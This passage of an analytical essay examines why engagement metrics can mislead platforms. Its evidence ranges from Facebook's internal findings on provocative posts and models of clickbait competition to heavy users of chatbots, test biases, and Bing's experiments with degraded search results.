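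If the model is roughly right, an ordinary A/B test would be a poor way to find the better policy. A 0.12% loss would be too small to detect in a test with the video app's 0.5% error, and a test that counted only first visits would show the full 10.6% loss.

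## Are the most engaging posts worse than the rest, and why?

Noise makes engagement overstate how good a popular post is, but noise alone doesn't make popular posts worse than ordinary ones. Several analyses by Facebook staff suggest that its most popular posts were in fact worse. If so, provocative posts may be common among those with the highest engagement (an extremal failure), or people may be writing posts to suit the metric (an adversarial failure). The pattern could also be an illusion, because a ranked feed can create it even when the posts' engagement and quality are unrelated.

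### Evidence from the top of the range

In a note of 15 November 2018, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that posts tend to draw more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules, even when people later say they disliked them. Facebook's research suggested that this happened wherever the company set the limit on what it allowed, and in almost every category of content, from news to revealing photos.

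Cunningham and colleagues list two later internal analyses by Facebook. In 2019, the company found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under its own scoring system. In 2020, it asked people whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1–2 percentiles, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than the average post.

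Asking users whether a post is bad for the world doesn't quite measure user benefit, because someone can enjoy a post and still think it is bad for the world. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Reach isn't exactly the same as user benefit or engagement. It counts the people who saw a post, so it depends on the author's follower count as well as on how readers react.

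More recent studies find something similar on other platforms. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed over 10 million posts on seven platforms, including X, LinkedIn and Mastodon. The same user got more engagement when posting lower-quality news than when posting higher-quality news, even on left-leaning platforms. Because this compares each user's posts with one another, the difference can't be explained by people who share unreliable news having more followers.

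Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers posts from October 2025 on topics such as health and migration in four EU countries. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation got about 10 times as much engagement per post as credible accounts, relative to audience size, and on YouTube they got about 11 times as much. The ratio on X was about 4 in the spring of 2025. People's tastes don't change that fast, so either the platform changed or the estimates are rough.

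Science Feedback also measured AI-generated content for the first time. About 24% of the misinformation it found on TikTok and 19% on YouTube was AI-generated. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. These figures don't show whether AI-generated posts attract more engagement than similar posts made by people.

Even if bad posts get more engagement each, they need not get most of it overall. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) gives these averages for news outlets on Facebook:

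| Quality of outlet | Reactions per post | Reactions per outlet per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,924 | 1,975,451 |
| Medium | 1,433 | 1,314,313 |
| High | 915 | 1,202,049 |

Low-quality outlets got about three times as many reactions per post as high-quality ones, but only about 1.6 times as many per year, because high-quality outlets posted roughly twice as often. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) estimates that around 20–30% of engagement went to low-quality news sites.

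The answer also depends on what "worse" means. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news posts on Facebook in six countries drew less engagement than other news posts, although outlets differed widely. The platform staff and academics whom Cunningham and colleagues brought together said that quality and engagement don't conflict everywhere. They reported the strongest conflict in political and health content, and in posts that spread through long chains of reshares.

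### How a ranked feed can create the pattern

Suppose posts have an engagement of 1, 2 or 3 and a quality of 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally common. Knowing a post's engagement then doesn't help predict its quality. The platform adds the two numbers and shows a post if the total is at least 4.

| Engagement | Quality of all posts | Quality of shown posts | Average quality of shown posts |
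|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Among the shown posts, engagement and quality have a correlation of −0.5, because a dull post had to be excellent to get into the feed, while a gripping one got in regardless of quality. An analyst who sees only the feed would conclude that engaging posts are worse.

This could explain the 2019 finding if Facebook's analysts looked only at posts that users had seen. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, though the people they consulted felt the evidence was often strong enough to infer a real conflict between quality and engagement.

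The trap explains the 2020 finding about reach less well. In the example, the average quality of the shown posts rises with their total, from 2 for those with a total of 4 to 2.5 for those with 5 and 3 for the one with 6. If reach simply rose with the total, the posts with the widest reach would be better than average, but Facebook found the opposite. This suggests but doesn't prove that the most engaging posts were worse, because followers and reshares also affect reach.

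People who share news can create the same effect without any algorithm. Mosleh and colleagues tried to collect every news post, including those that hardly anyone saw, but someone had chosen to post each link. If people post a story when it is either reliable enough or gripping enough, the unreliable stories they post will be unusually gripping.

Some of a top post's engagement also comes from being at the top. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders, in a simulation of Reddit's page of popular posts. Lower-ranked posts got about 40% less engagement, but rank didn't affect how people judged their quality.

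### Why chronological feeds had more bad content

Two studies found more bad posts in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, the opposite of what we would expect if engaging posts were worse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, moving users to chronological feeds in 2020 raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, users kept on a chronological feed for comparison had about an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" impressions.

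But the ranked feeds in both studies also used quality scores, which push suspect posts down. Switching to chronological order removed both the engagement predictions and at least some of the quality scores. Suppose 2% of posts in a chronological feed are untrustworthy, ranking by engagement alone would raise this to 4%, and adding quality scores would cut it to 1%. The chronological feed would then have twice as many untrustworthy posts as the ranked one, even though ranking by engagement alone increases their share.

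To separate the two effects, a platform would have to turn off its quality scores, rank posts by engagement, and see what people were shown. Facebook has kept some users on a feed with fewer quality scores, but the published results are about how much those people used the product.

### Provocative posts collect at the extreme

Suppose 2% of posts are provocative, and their engagement averages two standard deviations above that of ordinary posts, with the same spread. Among posts with the engagement of a typical ordinary post, fewer than 1 in 300 are provocative. Among the 1.2% of posts with the most engagement, about half are provocative. An analyst who studied typical posts would hardly notice the provocative ones, and might correctly find that engagement rises with quality in that range. Provocative posts are concentrated at the top even though nobody has changed what they write to suit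 the metric.

Some evidence supports this extremal explanation. Zuckerberg pointed out that sensational material also attracts people to cable news, and has attracted them to tabloids for over a century. Jennifer Allen, one of Mosleh's co-authors, told NYU Stern that the pattern they found also appears on platforms that don't rank by engagement, which suggests that it comes from human tendencies as well as technology. The adversarial explanation could still be true, because publishers post the same articles in many places, and a headline written to do well on Facebook will also attract people on platforms that don't rank by engagement.

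### Publishers respond to the formula

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively consuming professional content, which research had suggested was bad for their mental health. The new ranking favoured posts that drew comments and reactions. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a formula in which an emoji reaction such as "angry" or "love" counted five times as much as a like.

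The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which earned many comments and reactions. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. These findings are better evidence for an adversarial failure than a comparison of popular and unpopular posts would be, because the researchers saw publishers change what they wrote.

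Facebook could easily have missed this in its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 test against a holdout group, the new ranking raised the number of people with the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But both groups read posts from the same publishers, so much of the harm from angrier posts would cancel out of the comparison.

Some page owners raised engagement by reposting copied content that had already earned high engagement. In 2019 Jeff Allen, who then worked at Facebook, found that this was the main tactic of people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, who ran many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American audiences. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that three-quarters of the people who saw their posts followed none of the pages. Facebook's recommender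 had put the posts in their feeds.

A copied post can be just as enjoyable as the original, so people may have liked much of what they saw. But they were misled about who ran the page, and the reward for a popular post went to someone who hadn't made it. Facebook also paid some publishers a share of advertising revenue. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021), putting the same article on several pages could get up to twice as many users to click on it.

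In *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022*, Jeff Allen found that unoriginal posts from anonymous accounts still dominated Facebook's most-viewed short videos, and that 17.5% of Facebook's top content broke the company's rules.

### A model of quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out what happens when creators compete for engagement. Each creator makes one post and chooses two things: q, the effort put into quality, and g, the amount of clickbait or similar tricks. In a simple version of the model:

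value to the user = q − g/t + α

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the baseline value of a post whose creator made no effort. γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. Users ignore any post worth less than zero to them. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among the rest, and that post's creator earns 1.

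In an example with two creators, identical users with t = 1, a baseline of α = 1, and tricks that take no effort (γ = 0), a post of quality 0.5 is worth 1.5 to users before any tricks. Tricks raise engagement, so the creator keeps adding them until g = 1.5 and the post is worth zero. Stopping earlier would give up engagement that might have won the top place. Both creators do this, so users get no benefit from either post.

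If the platform instead picks at random from the acceptable posts, neither quality nor tricks improve a creator's chances, so neither creator makes any effort. Users then get the baseline of 1.

| How the platform chooses | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

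The last row is an ideal, since a platform usually can't observe quality directly. Ranking by engagement gets creators to put in just as much quality, but the tricks cancel all the benefit.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that with identical users and a positive baseline, engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendation. If the baseline is zero or negative, users get zero benefit under either system, and under random recommendation creators put in at most the minimum effort that makes a post acceptable.

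The result can reverse when users differ in their tolerance. In a version of the model about watch time, where tricks keep people watching after they have stopped benefiting, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of users in which engagement ranking does better than random recommendation. A video that is barely acceptable to less tolerant users still has some value for more tolerant ones, so some users keep part of the benefit of quality. The two tolerances are fairly close in these cases, and random recommendation can do better again when they are far enough apart. Immorlica and colleagues leave open which approach is better in general.

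Differences between users can also make ranking by engagement produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues find a case of this with many types of users whose tolerances are far apart. Each creator can expect to win only a small share of the users and therefore invests little in quality. When users are identical, ranking by quality never produces more engagement than ranking by engagement.

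If the model is right, comparing the most engaging posts with the rest may miss the harm from competition. When users are identical and tricks cost something, posts with more tricks have at least as much quality, because creators need the quality to keep people reading. In the example with free tricks, the most and least engaging posts are both worth zero to users. An analyst would find that the top posts are no worse than the others, even though competition had made every post worse.

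Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between tricks and quality on tweets that 1,730 people had rated. They used anger as the measure of tricks and the number of favourites as the measure of quality, and found a correlation of 0.13 between the two in the ranked feed. This is weak evidence of a link because favourites are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that anger attracts them.

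Immorlica and colleagues also find that identical users see lower quality when tricks take more effort, because creators then spend more of their effort on the tricks. They therefore suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the work of figuring them out. However, higher quality doesn't necessarily make users better off. In the table, tricks take no effort and quality is as high as under the ideal ranking, but users still get nothing.

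The model also assumes that users can judge a post before reading it, so they skip any post that would leave them worse off. Science Feedback found unlabelled AI-generated videos in which avatars posed as medical professionals. If viewers believe the avatar, they won't leave when the video becomes worthless or harmful to them, so they can end up worse off than if they hadn't watched.

### Quality scores and mixed audiences

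Zuckerberg's remedy was to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the limit. He argued that stricter rules wouldn't be enough, because engagement would rise towards the new limit just as it had towards the old one. Reducing distribution helps under either explanation, since it means fewer people see the provocative posts that already exist and it removes the reward for making more.

In 2020, Facebook tried demoting posts that a model predicted users would call bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that this made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a version that demoted more posts but pushed each one down less. That version left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first, and sessions and time spent didn't fall.

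A quality score is another proxy, and people can game it too. For example, Facebook has scored websites partly by their position in the network of links between sites, which gives publishers a reason to trade links. People can also use a score against others. Facebook built a detector for "hate bait", posts that provoke a flood of hateful comments, but used it only in groups. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible, told Roose and colleagues that using it on pages might let bad actors reduce a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments. Two people with knowledge of the decision said instead that Facebook kept the detector off pages because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers.

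Reports and blocks have the same weakness. Some users report posts to limit how many people see them, so platforms cap the effect of reports or score how trustworthy each user is.

A platform can also look at who engages with a post. Suppose a partisan post gets 100 likes from one political camp and none from the other, while a post with broader appeal gets 40 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the partisan post first, but ranking by likes from the less enthusiastic camp puts the broader post first. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying. Twitter used approval from a mixed audience to choose which user-written corrections to show under tweets, and its researchers found that people rated the chosen corrections as more helpful.

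To do well under such a rule, a publisher has to please both camps or control accounts in both. Coordinated engagement is already common. In a survey reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 users said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In the paper's simulation, readers of popular books on the site Goodreads engaged with neglected authors, and recommendations improved for people who wanted those authors. A troll farm could use the same method to make the audience for its own posts look mixed, but it would need convincing accounts in both camps, which takes more work than adding likes to a total.

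## Does the link between use and benefit break among the heaviest users?

The heaviest users of an app may differ in kind from ordinary users, just as posts with extreme engagement can differ in kind from ordinary posts. Satisfaction could rise with time spent for nearly all users, while the few who spend the most time benefit little or end up worse off. A company that looks only at averages could easily miss this.

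### What an average leaves out

Suppose 990 people use an app for 20 minutes a day and 10 people use it for 300. The heavy users are only 1% of the total, but they supply 3,000 of the 22,800 minutes, or 13%. The company then makes a change that adds 20% to the heavy users' time and takes 2% from everyone else's. Each group affects the average in proportion to its minutes:

change in average time = 0.13 × 20% − 0.87 × 2% ≈ +0.9%

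The company sees a gain and probably keeps the change, although 99% of people now use the app less.

An average from a satisfaction survey has a different weakness, because it counts each person once. If the change lowered heavy users' satisfaction by a full standard deviation and left everyone else's alone, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that drop would take about 157,000 people per group, while a test on heavy users alone would need about 16. The company would have to choose the heavy users by their use before the test, since the change itself affects who uses the app heavily afterwards.

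Real use can be far more concentrated than in this example. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analysed data that a parental monitoring app collected from 6,488 American children and teenagers between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third of them, 2,072, used generative AI apps such as ChatGPT. These users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. Three-quarters averaged 0.84 minutes or less, and the heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes.

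These figures imply that the top quarter of users accounted for at least 87% of the time. The heaviest user alone accounted for about 3.5%, and the lighter half together for at most 3.8%. The measurements rely heavily on typing, so they leave out some of the time people spent reading replies. Families who install a monitoring app may also differ from other families. The data contain no measure of wellbeing.

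### Short tests include too many frequent visitors

A test can only include people who open the app while the test is running. A one-week test is certain to include someone who visits every day but will probably miss someone who visits once a month. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias.

Say an app has 1,000 users. A hundred of them open it every day, and each of the other 900 has a one-in-thirty chance of opening it on any given day. A change raises the daily users' satisfaction by 1 point and lowers the occasional users' by 0.5.

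| Length of test | Daily visitors included | Occasional visitors included | Average change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 30 | +0.65 |
| 7 days | 100 | 190 | +0.02 |
| 14 days | 100 | 340 | −0.16 |
| All users | 100 | 900 | −0.35 |

The company would keep the change after a one-day test and drop it after a two-week test. It could correct for the bias by giving more weight to the occasional visitors who showed up, but only if those who didn't would have reacted the same way. Sigerson and colleagues list this problem among the open challenges of predicting long-run effects.

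Because of activity bias, a short test overrepresents frequent visitors, so a company that reports their results separately has a better chance of noticing that a change harms them. But the test can still miss heavy users who visit infrequently, such as someone who opens the app once a week for six hours.

### Does benefit fall at high use?

The "Goldilocks" hypothesis, which researchers have applied to adolescents' screen time, holds that teenagers do best with a moderate amount and slightly worse with very little or a lot. Large surveys have found this pattern, though the differences in wellbeing are small. Critics object that such surveys often rely on teenagers' own estimates of their time, lump together very different activities, and can't show whether screen time causes the differences.

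A small effect across a whole survey can also hide a large one among the heaviest users. If the heaviest 1% of users had wellbeing one standard deviation below everyone else's, heavy use would account for only about 1% of the variation in wellbeing.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and see a decline that isn't there. If benefit rises with use and then levels off, a parabola fitted to the data may still turn down at the far end, because a parabola can't stay flat. If the sample has few very heavy users, the analyst will have little data to check the curve against there. The analyst has to look at the heavy users' own data to find out whether benefit falls at that end.

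OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied people who talk to ChatGPT a great deal. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports nearly 40 million interactions. That figure probably counts the separate checks, since Phang and colleagues report about 36 million of them.

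They compared "power users" with randomly chosen users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. A power user was anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study. Every kind of emotional cue was more common in power users' conversations, and some were more than twice as common.

Most of the emotional use came from a minority of the power users. Phang and colleagues ranked about 6,000 of them, who mostly spoke English, by how often each emotional cue appeared in their conversations. For most cues, the majority of users rarely or never showed the cue. It appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Most of the heaviest voice users mainly talked to ChatGPT about other things, so heavy use alone is a poor sign of emotional use. OpenAI warns that the effects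 of emotional use may not be noticeable in platform averages.

Emotional conversations aren't necessarily harmful, and the platform data can't show whether these were. In a four-week trial run alongside the analysis, the participants who used ChatGPT most became more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less, but they had chosen how much to use it. Phang and colleagues also followed power users for up to three months. Emotional cues mostly held steady or became less common, but they increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

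The results may not apply to people who type. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text.

### What OpenAI's figures on teenagers can show

OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use in October 2026, in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. The Indian Express reports that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, more than 80% of those with sessions over three hours made at least one request related to learning.

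Company data like these have an advantage because OpenAI can measure use directly on a huge number of accounts, without relying on anyone's memory. If the figures are right, the typical teenage user doesn't spend hours a day on ChatGPT.

An average below 15 minutes can still include a lot of heavy use. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours on ChatGPT every day, they would add 3.6 minutes to the average, about a quarter of the total. If the same 2% had one such session in several months, they would add almost nothing. Percentiles of daily time and the top 1%'s share of all minutes would be more informative than the average.

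The learning figure is weak evidence about how people spend long sessions. Suppose a session contains 100 requests, and each has a 2% chance of being about learning. The chance that at least one is about learning is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. More than 80% of users could therefore make at least one request about learning even if 98% of their requests had nothing to do with it. Long sessions may well consist mostly of homework, but OpenAI would need to report the share of time spent on homework to show this.

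OpenAI also has to work out who is a teenager. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI moves people to the teen version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The figures may leave out a 16-year-old who claims to be an adult if the system doesn't detect that they are under 18. They also leave out the time teenagers spend with other companies' chatbots.

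Some of those companies report much heavier use. Character.ai's chief executive says people spend an average of 80 minutes a day chatting with its AI-generated characters, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That average may not include everyone who uses the app. If it covers only people who open the app on a given day, and a quarter of monthly users do so, the average across all monthly users is 20 minutes a day.

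Outsiders can check only part of this. On the day OpenAI released its figures, the non-profit Common Sense Media published results from testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents with more than a dozen accounts it had created. OpenAI disputed the results. Tests like these can reveal faults in a product, but they can't measure how much time real teenagers spend on it. Figures on time spent, whoever publishes them, also don't show whether the heaviest users benefit.

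### Three explanations for a bad outcome

Suppose a company asks its users about their wellbeing and finds that its heaviest users have lower wellbeing than everyone else. One possible explanation is that, beyond some number of hours, use starts to cut into sleep, schoolwork or time with friends, so that extra time would harm almost anyone. This would be an extremal failure in the strict sense.

Heavy users may instead have differed from other users to begin with. Someone who uses a chatbot for hours because they are lonely, for example, would have scored low on wellbeing without it. The extra hours might then do no harm, or even help.

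Heavy users may instead be using the product for different things. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, studied what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. They grouped the text by user, app and day, which gave 42,355 app-days. On 62% of these, the user treated the chatbot as a tool, for example to solve a maths problem. Violent content and sexual role-play each appeared on 15% of app-days, and romantic role-play on 8%. But people typed most on days with violent content, followed by days with sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. These uses therefore make up more of the typing than their share of days suggests.

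Role-play naturally involves a lot of typing, and the study didn't measure whether it harmed anyone. But the study does show how the mix of activities can change as use increases, and such a change can bend the overall curve relating use to benefit, even if there is no threshold where the effect of use changes. Suppose ten minutes of homework help gives a user one point of benefit and ten minutes of role-play takes one away.

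| Minutes a day | Homework help | Role-play | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | +2 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | +4 |
| 300 | 60 | 240 | −18 |

Benefit rises and then falls, as in the Goldilocks curve, but each activity is worth the same per minute however long someone does it.

One experiment could help separate these explanations. The company would choose people who had used the product for more than, say, two hours a day over the previous month, and measure their wellbeing. It would then offer a randomly chosen half of them a daily limit, record what everyone used the product for, and measure wellbeing again a few months later.

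| Explanation | Wellbeing before heavy use began | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change of regime | Similar to other people's | Helps, whatever people used the product for |
| Different people | Already low | Doesn't help, and may hurt |
| Different use | Could be either | Helps mainly when it cuts the harmful activity |

The measurement before the experiment comes too late for the middle column, because these people are already heavy users by then. The company would also need their answers from when they were new to the product.

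If the limit improved wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the company would need about 390 people per group to detect it. If only half of those offered the limit kept to it, the average effect would halve and each group would need nearly 1,570 people. A company with millions of users could find that many. It should also measure time on other apps, because people may move to those, as some of Meta's users did when Meta took them off its ranked feed. A limit that only moved people to another app might show no benefit even if long hours on screens were harming them.

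More than one explanation can be true. Long hours may harm people who are already struggling and leave others unaffected. The limit would then mainly help people who were already struggling, so the company would have to compare the limit's effects across starting levels of wellbeing.

### Limits and discounted minutes

A cap on daily use works best when benefit falls once use passes a certain point. In the earlier example of a video app, well-spent minutes peaked at 100 minutes of viewing. A 100-minute cap would raise a 150-minute viewer's well-spent minutes from 37.5 to 50 and wouldn't affect anyone who watched less than 100 minutes.

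If the heavy users are different people, the same cap may take away something that helps them. If the problem is the kind of use, a cap can cut helpful use along with harmful use. For the 300-minute user in the homework example, a 60-minute cap that cut both activities in proportion would improve the total from −18 to −3.6. Removing only the role-play would raise it to +6.

Companies may also adopt limits because of lawsuits. The Indian Express reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. The settlement doesn't establish whether those claims were true or whether less use will make teenagers better off. Researchers could learn more about the effect of less use if the limits reached different groups at different times.

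A company can also change how it counts minutes without changing how much time people spend. If it counts each person's minutes only up to 60 a day, or takes the square root of each person's time, very heavy users count for less. For the app with 990 light and 10 heavy users, these metrics lead to a different conclusion about the change.

| Metric | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | 22,800 | 23,004 | +0.9% |
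| Minutes up to 60 per person | 20,400 | 20,004 | −1.9% |
| Sum of square roots | 4,601 | 4,573 | −0.6% |

Both alternatives fall, which is consistent with 99% of people using the app less. But counting minutes only up to 60 removes the company's reason to add minutes beyond that point without giving it a reason to reduce them. A heavy user could go from 300 minutes to 600 without affecting the metric.

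Discounting also has a drawback when heavy use is beneficial. A student revising for an exam may benefit as much from a fourth hour of help as from the first, but the company would have less reason to make that hour better. The company would need evidence that extra minutes do harm before counting them as a loss.

### When reminders backfire

A break reminder lets the user decide whether to stop. OpenAI shows teenagers more frequent reminders when they spend a long time in ChatGPT. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

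Without a comparison group, it's unclear how much of this the reminders caused. Suppose that without a reminder these conversations would have lasted another ten minutes on average, and were equally likely to end at any moment. Then 39% would have ended within five minutes. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder in a random sample of conversations. It would also need to measure total time over the following days, since someone who takes a short break may come straight back.

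A field experiment with such a comparison group found that reminders increased use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a spring 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it slightly boosted these videos in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. Each user could receive at most one boosted video, and a typical user receives about 400 videos a day.

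Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no change, as one would expect if the boost worked only during those hours.

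Only about 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. From this, Luo and colleagues estimate that getting a reminder because of the boost raised late-night use by 93% of the average for all users in the comparison group. That average includes people who never used the app at night, who made up about a third of the whole sample. The people who got reminders probably already used the app more than average at night, so their own percentage increase would have been smaller.

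Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to the recommender. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those users would enjoy them. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then showed people more of certain kinds of entertainment. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, and the share about books was 2.4% lower.

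They also considered whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. This is hard to rule out entirely, because people watched a larger share of what the app showed them in almost every category. Better recommendations could cause this, but so could a greater desire to watch videos.

Some people may have benefited from the extra time if the recommender got better at finding videos they liked. But the main outcomes all measured app use, so they don't show how much sleep anyone lost. The result also depends on the reminder being a video that the recommender could learn from. A message outside the feed wouldn't produce the same effect if the platform kept responses to it out of the recommender's data.

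## When do distress, loneliness and unmet needs cause the use?

Some people use a product a lot because they have a problem it hasn't solved, or because they are lonely or upset. In these cases, higher engagement can be a sign that the product is benefiting them less.

### Three causal pictures

Suppose a survey finds that lonelier people spend more time with a chatbot. Loneliness may cause the use, the use may cause loneliness, or a third factor may cause both. For example, someone who loses a job has more time to chat and misses the company of colleagues.

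All three pictures fit the survey, but they predict different results when an experimenter steps in and changes one thing.

| Picture | Experimenter raises use | Experimenter lowers use | Experimenter meets the need another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need causes use | Need stays the same, or falls if the product helps | Need stays the same, or rises if the product was helping | Use falls |
| Use causes need | Need rises | Need falls | Use stays the same |
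| A third factor causes both | Need stays the same | Need stays the same | Use stays the same |

In the last row, need and use fall together only when the third factor goes away, for example when the person finds a new job.

If need causes use, a product that meets the need loses engagement. If a chatbot helps a lonely user make friends, the user has less reason to open it. A company that compares two versions of the chatbot by time spent may keep the version that leaves people lonely. This is a causal failure, because need raises the metric even when the product doesn't benefit the user. Helping reduces engagement less when the need keeps coming back. People want a weather forecast every morning, so a forecasting app doesn't lose visits by being right, but someone who has got over a breakup may not need that kind of help again for years.

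Need and use can also feed each other. Say a breakup adds one point of loneliness, and each point of loneliness adds half a point of chatbot use. If each point of use then changes loneliness by b points, the effects go round the loop and settle at

loneliness = 1 / (1 − 0.5 × b)

| Effect of a point of use on loneliness (b) | Loneliness after the breakup | Chatbot use after the breakup |
|---|---|---|
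| −0.4 (the chatbot helps) | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| +0.4 (the chatbot harms) | 1.25 | 0.63 |

In every row, people with worse troubles are lonelier and use the chatbot more, so use would correlate with loneliness in a survey even for the chatbot that helps. People use the harmful chatbot 50% more than the helpful one.

### Worse search results, more searching

The evidence is clearest for unfinished tasks, because a search company can make its product worse for a random group of users and count how often they try again. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Bing did this by accident when a bug in an experiment gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more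 relevant than the results. Microsoft tracked Bing's progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, and the bug improved both.

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three factors:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

They argue that Bing should try to raise sessions per user, since satisfied people come back, and to lower searches per session, as long as people still complete their tasks. Without that condition, fewer searches would count as an improvement even when people had given up.

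*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes the test in which Microsoft deliberately degraded Bing's results. The test ran for 47 days in early 2011 with 2.2 million users, about half of whom were given an older, less accurate ranking algorithm. On the first day, this group made 3.66 different searches per session, compared with 3.57 in the other group. Its sessions per user also rose for three days, though not by a statistically significant amount, and then declined. The decline took almost two weeks to become significant.

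Users with the old, worse algorithm were active on 4.500 days on average, barely fewer than the 4.515 for the others. Many people never noticed a difference, because the top three results often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 5,000 people in each group who made a search for which the old algorithm gave much worse top results, and who first did so after the third week. Among those who got the worse results, sessions fell by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. The number of different searches rose for about a week, then also fell below the comparison group's. These people also made up to 40% more of the simplest searches, such as typing "facebook" to reach Facebook. They still used the search engine, but apparently trusted it with easier tasks.

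Failure can raise engagement if people keep trying until they succeed. When a helper solves a problem on 80% of visits, people need 1/0.8 = 1.25 visits on average. When it solves the problem on only 40%, they need 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the worse helper gets twice as many visits. The difference shrinks if some people give up.

| | Solves 80% of the time | Solves 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits per problem, if nobody gives up | 1.25 | 2.5 |
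| Average visits per problem, if half give up after each failure | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| Problems never solved, if half give up after each failure | 11% | 43% |

Even when half the people give up after each failure, the worse helper gets 29% more sessions per problem. It loses its lead in total sessions only once people bring it at least 22% fewer problems. People may take months to lose trust in it, and those with no good alternative may never stop using it.

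On a search engine, most retries happen within a session. But someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a boiler may try the advice, fail, and come back the next day, so the failure produces a return visit.

Most product changes probably don't behave like this. According to Sigerson and colleagues, people who run experiments for large platforms think effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the exceptions include changes to the quality or relevance of content, which determine whether people get what they came for.

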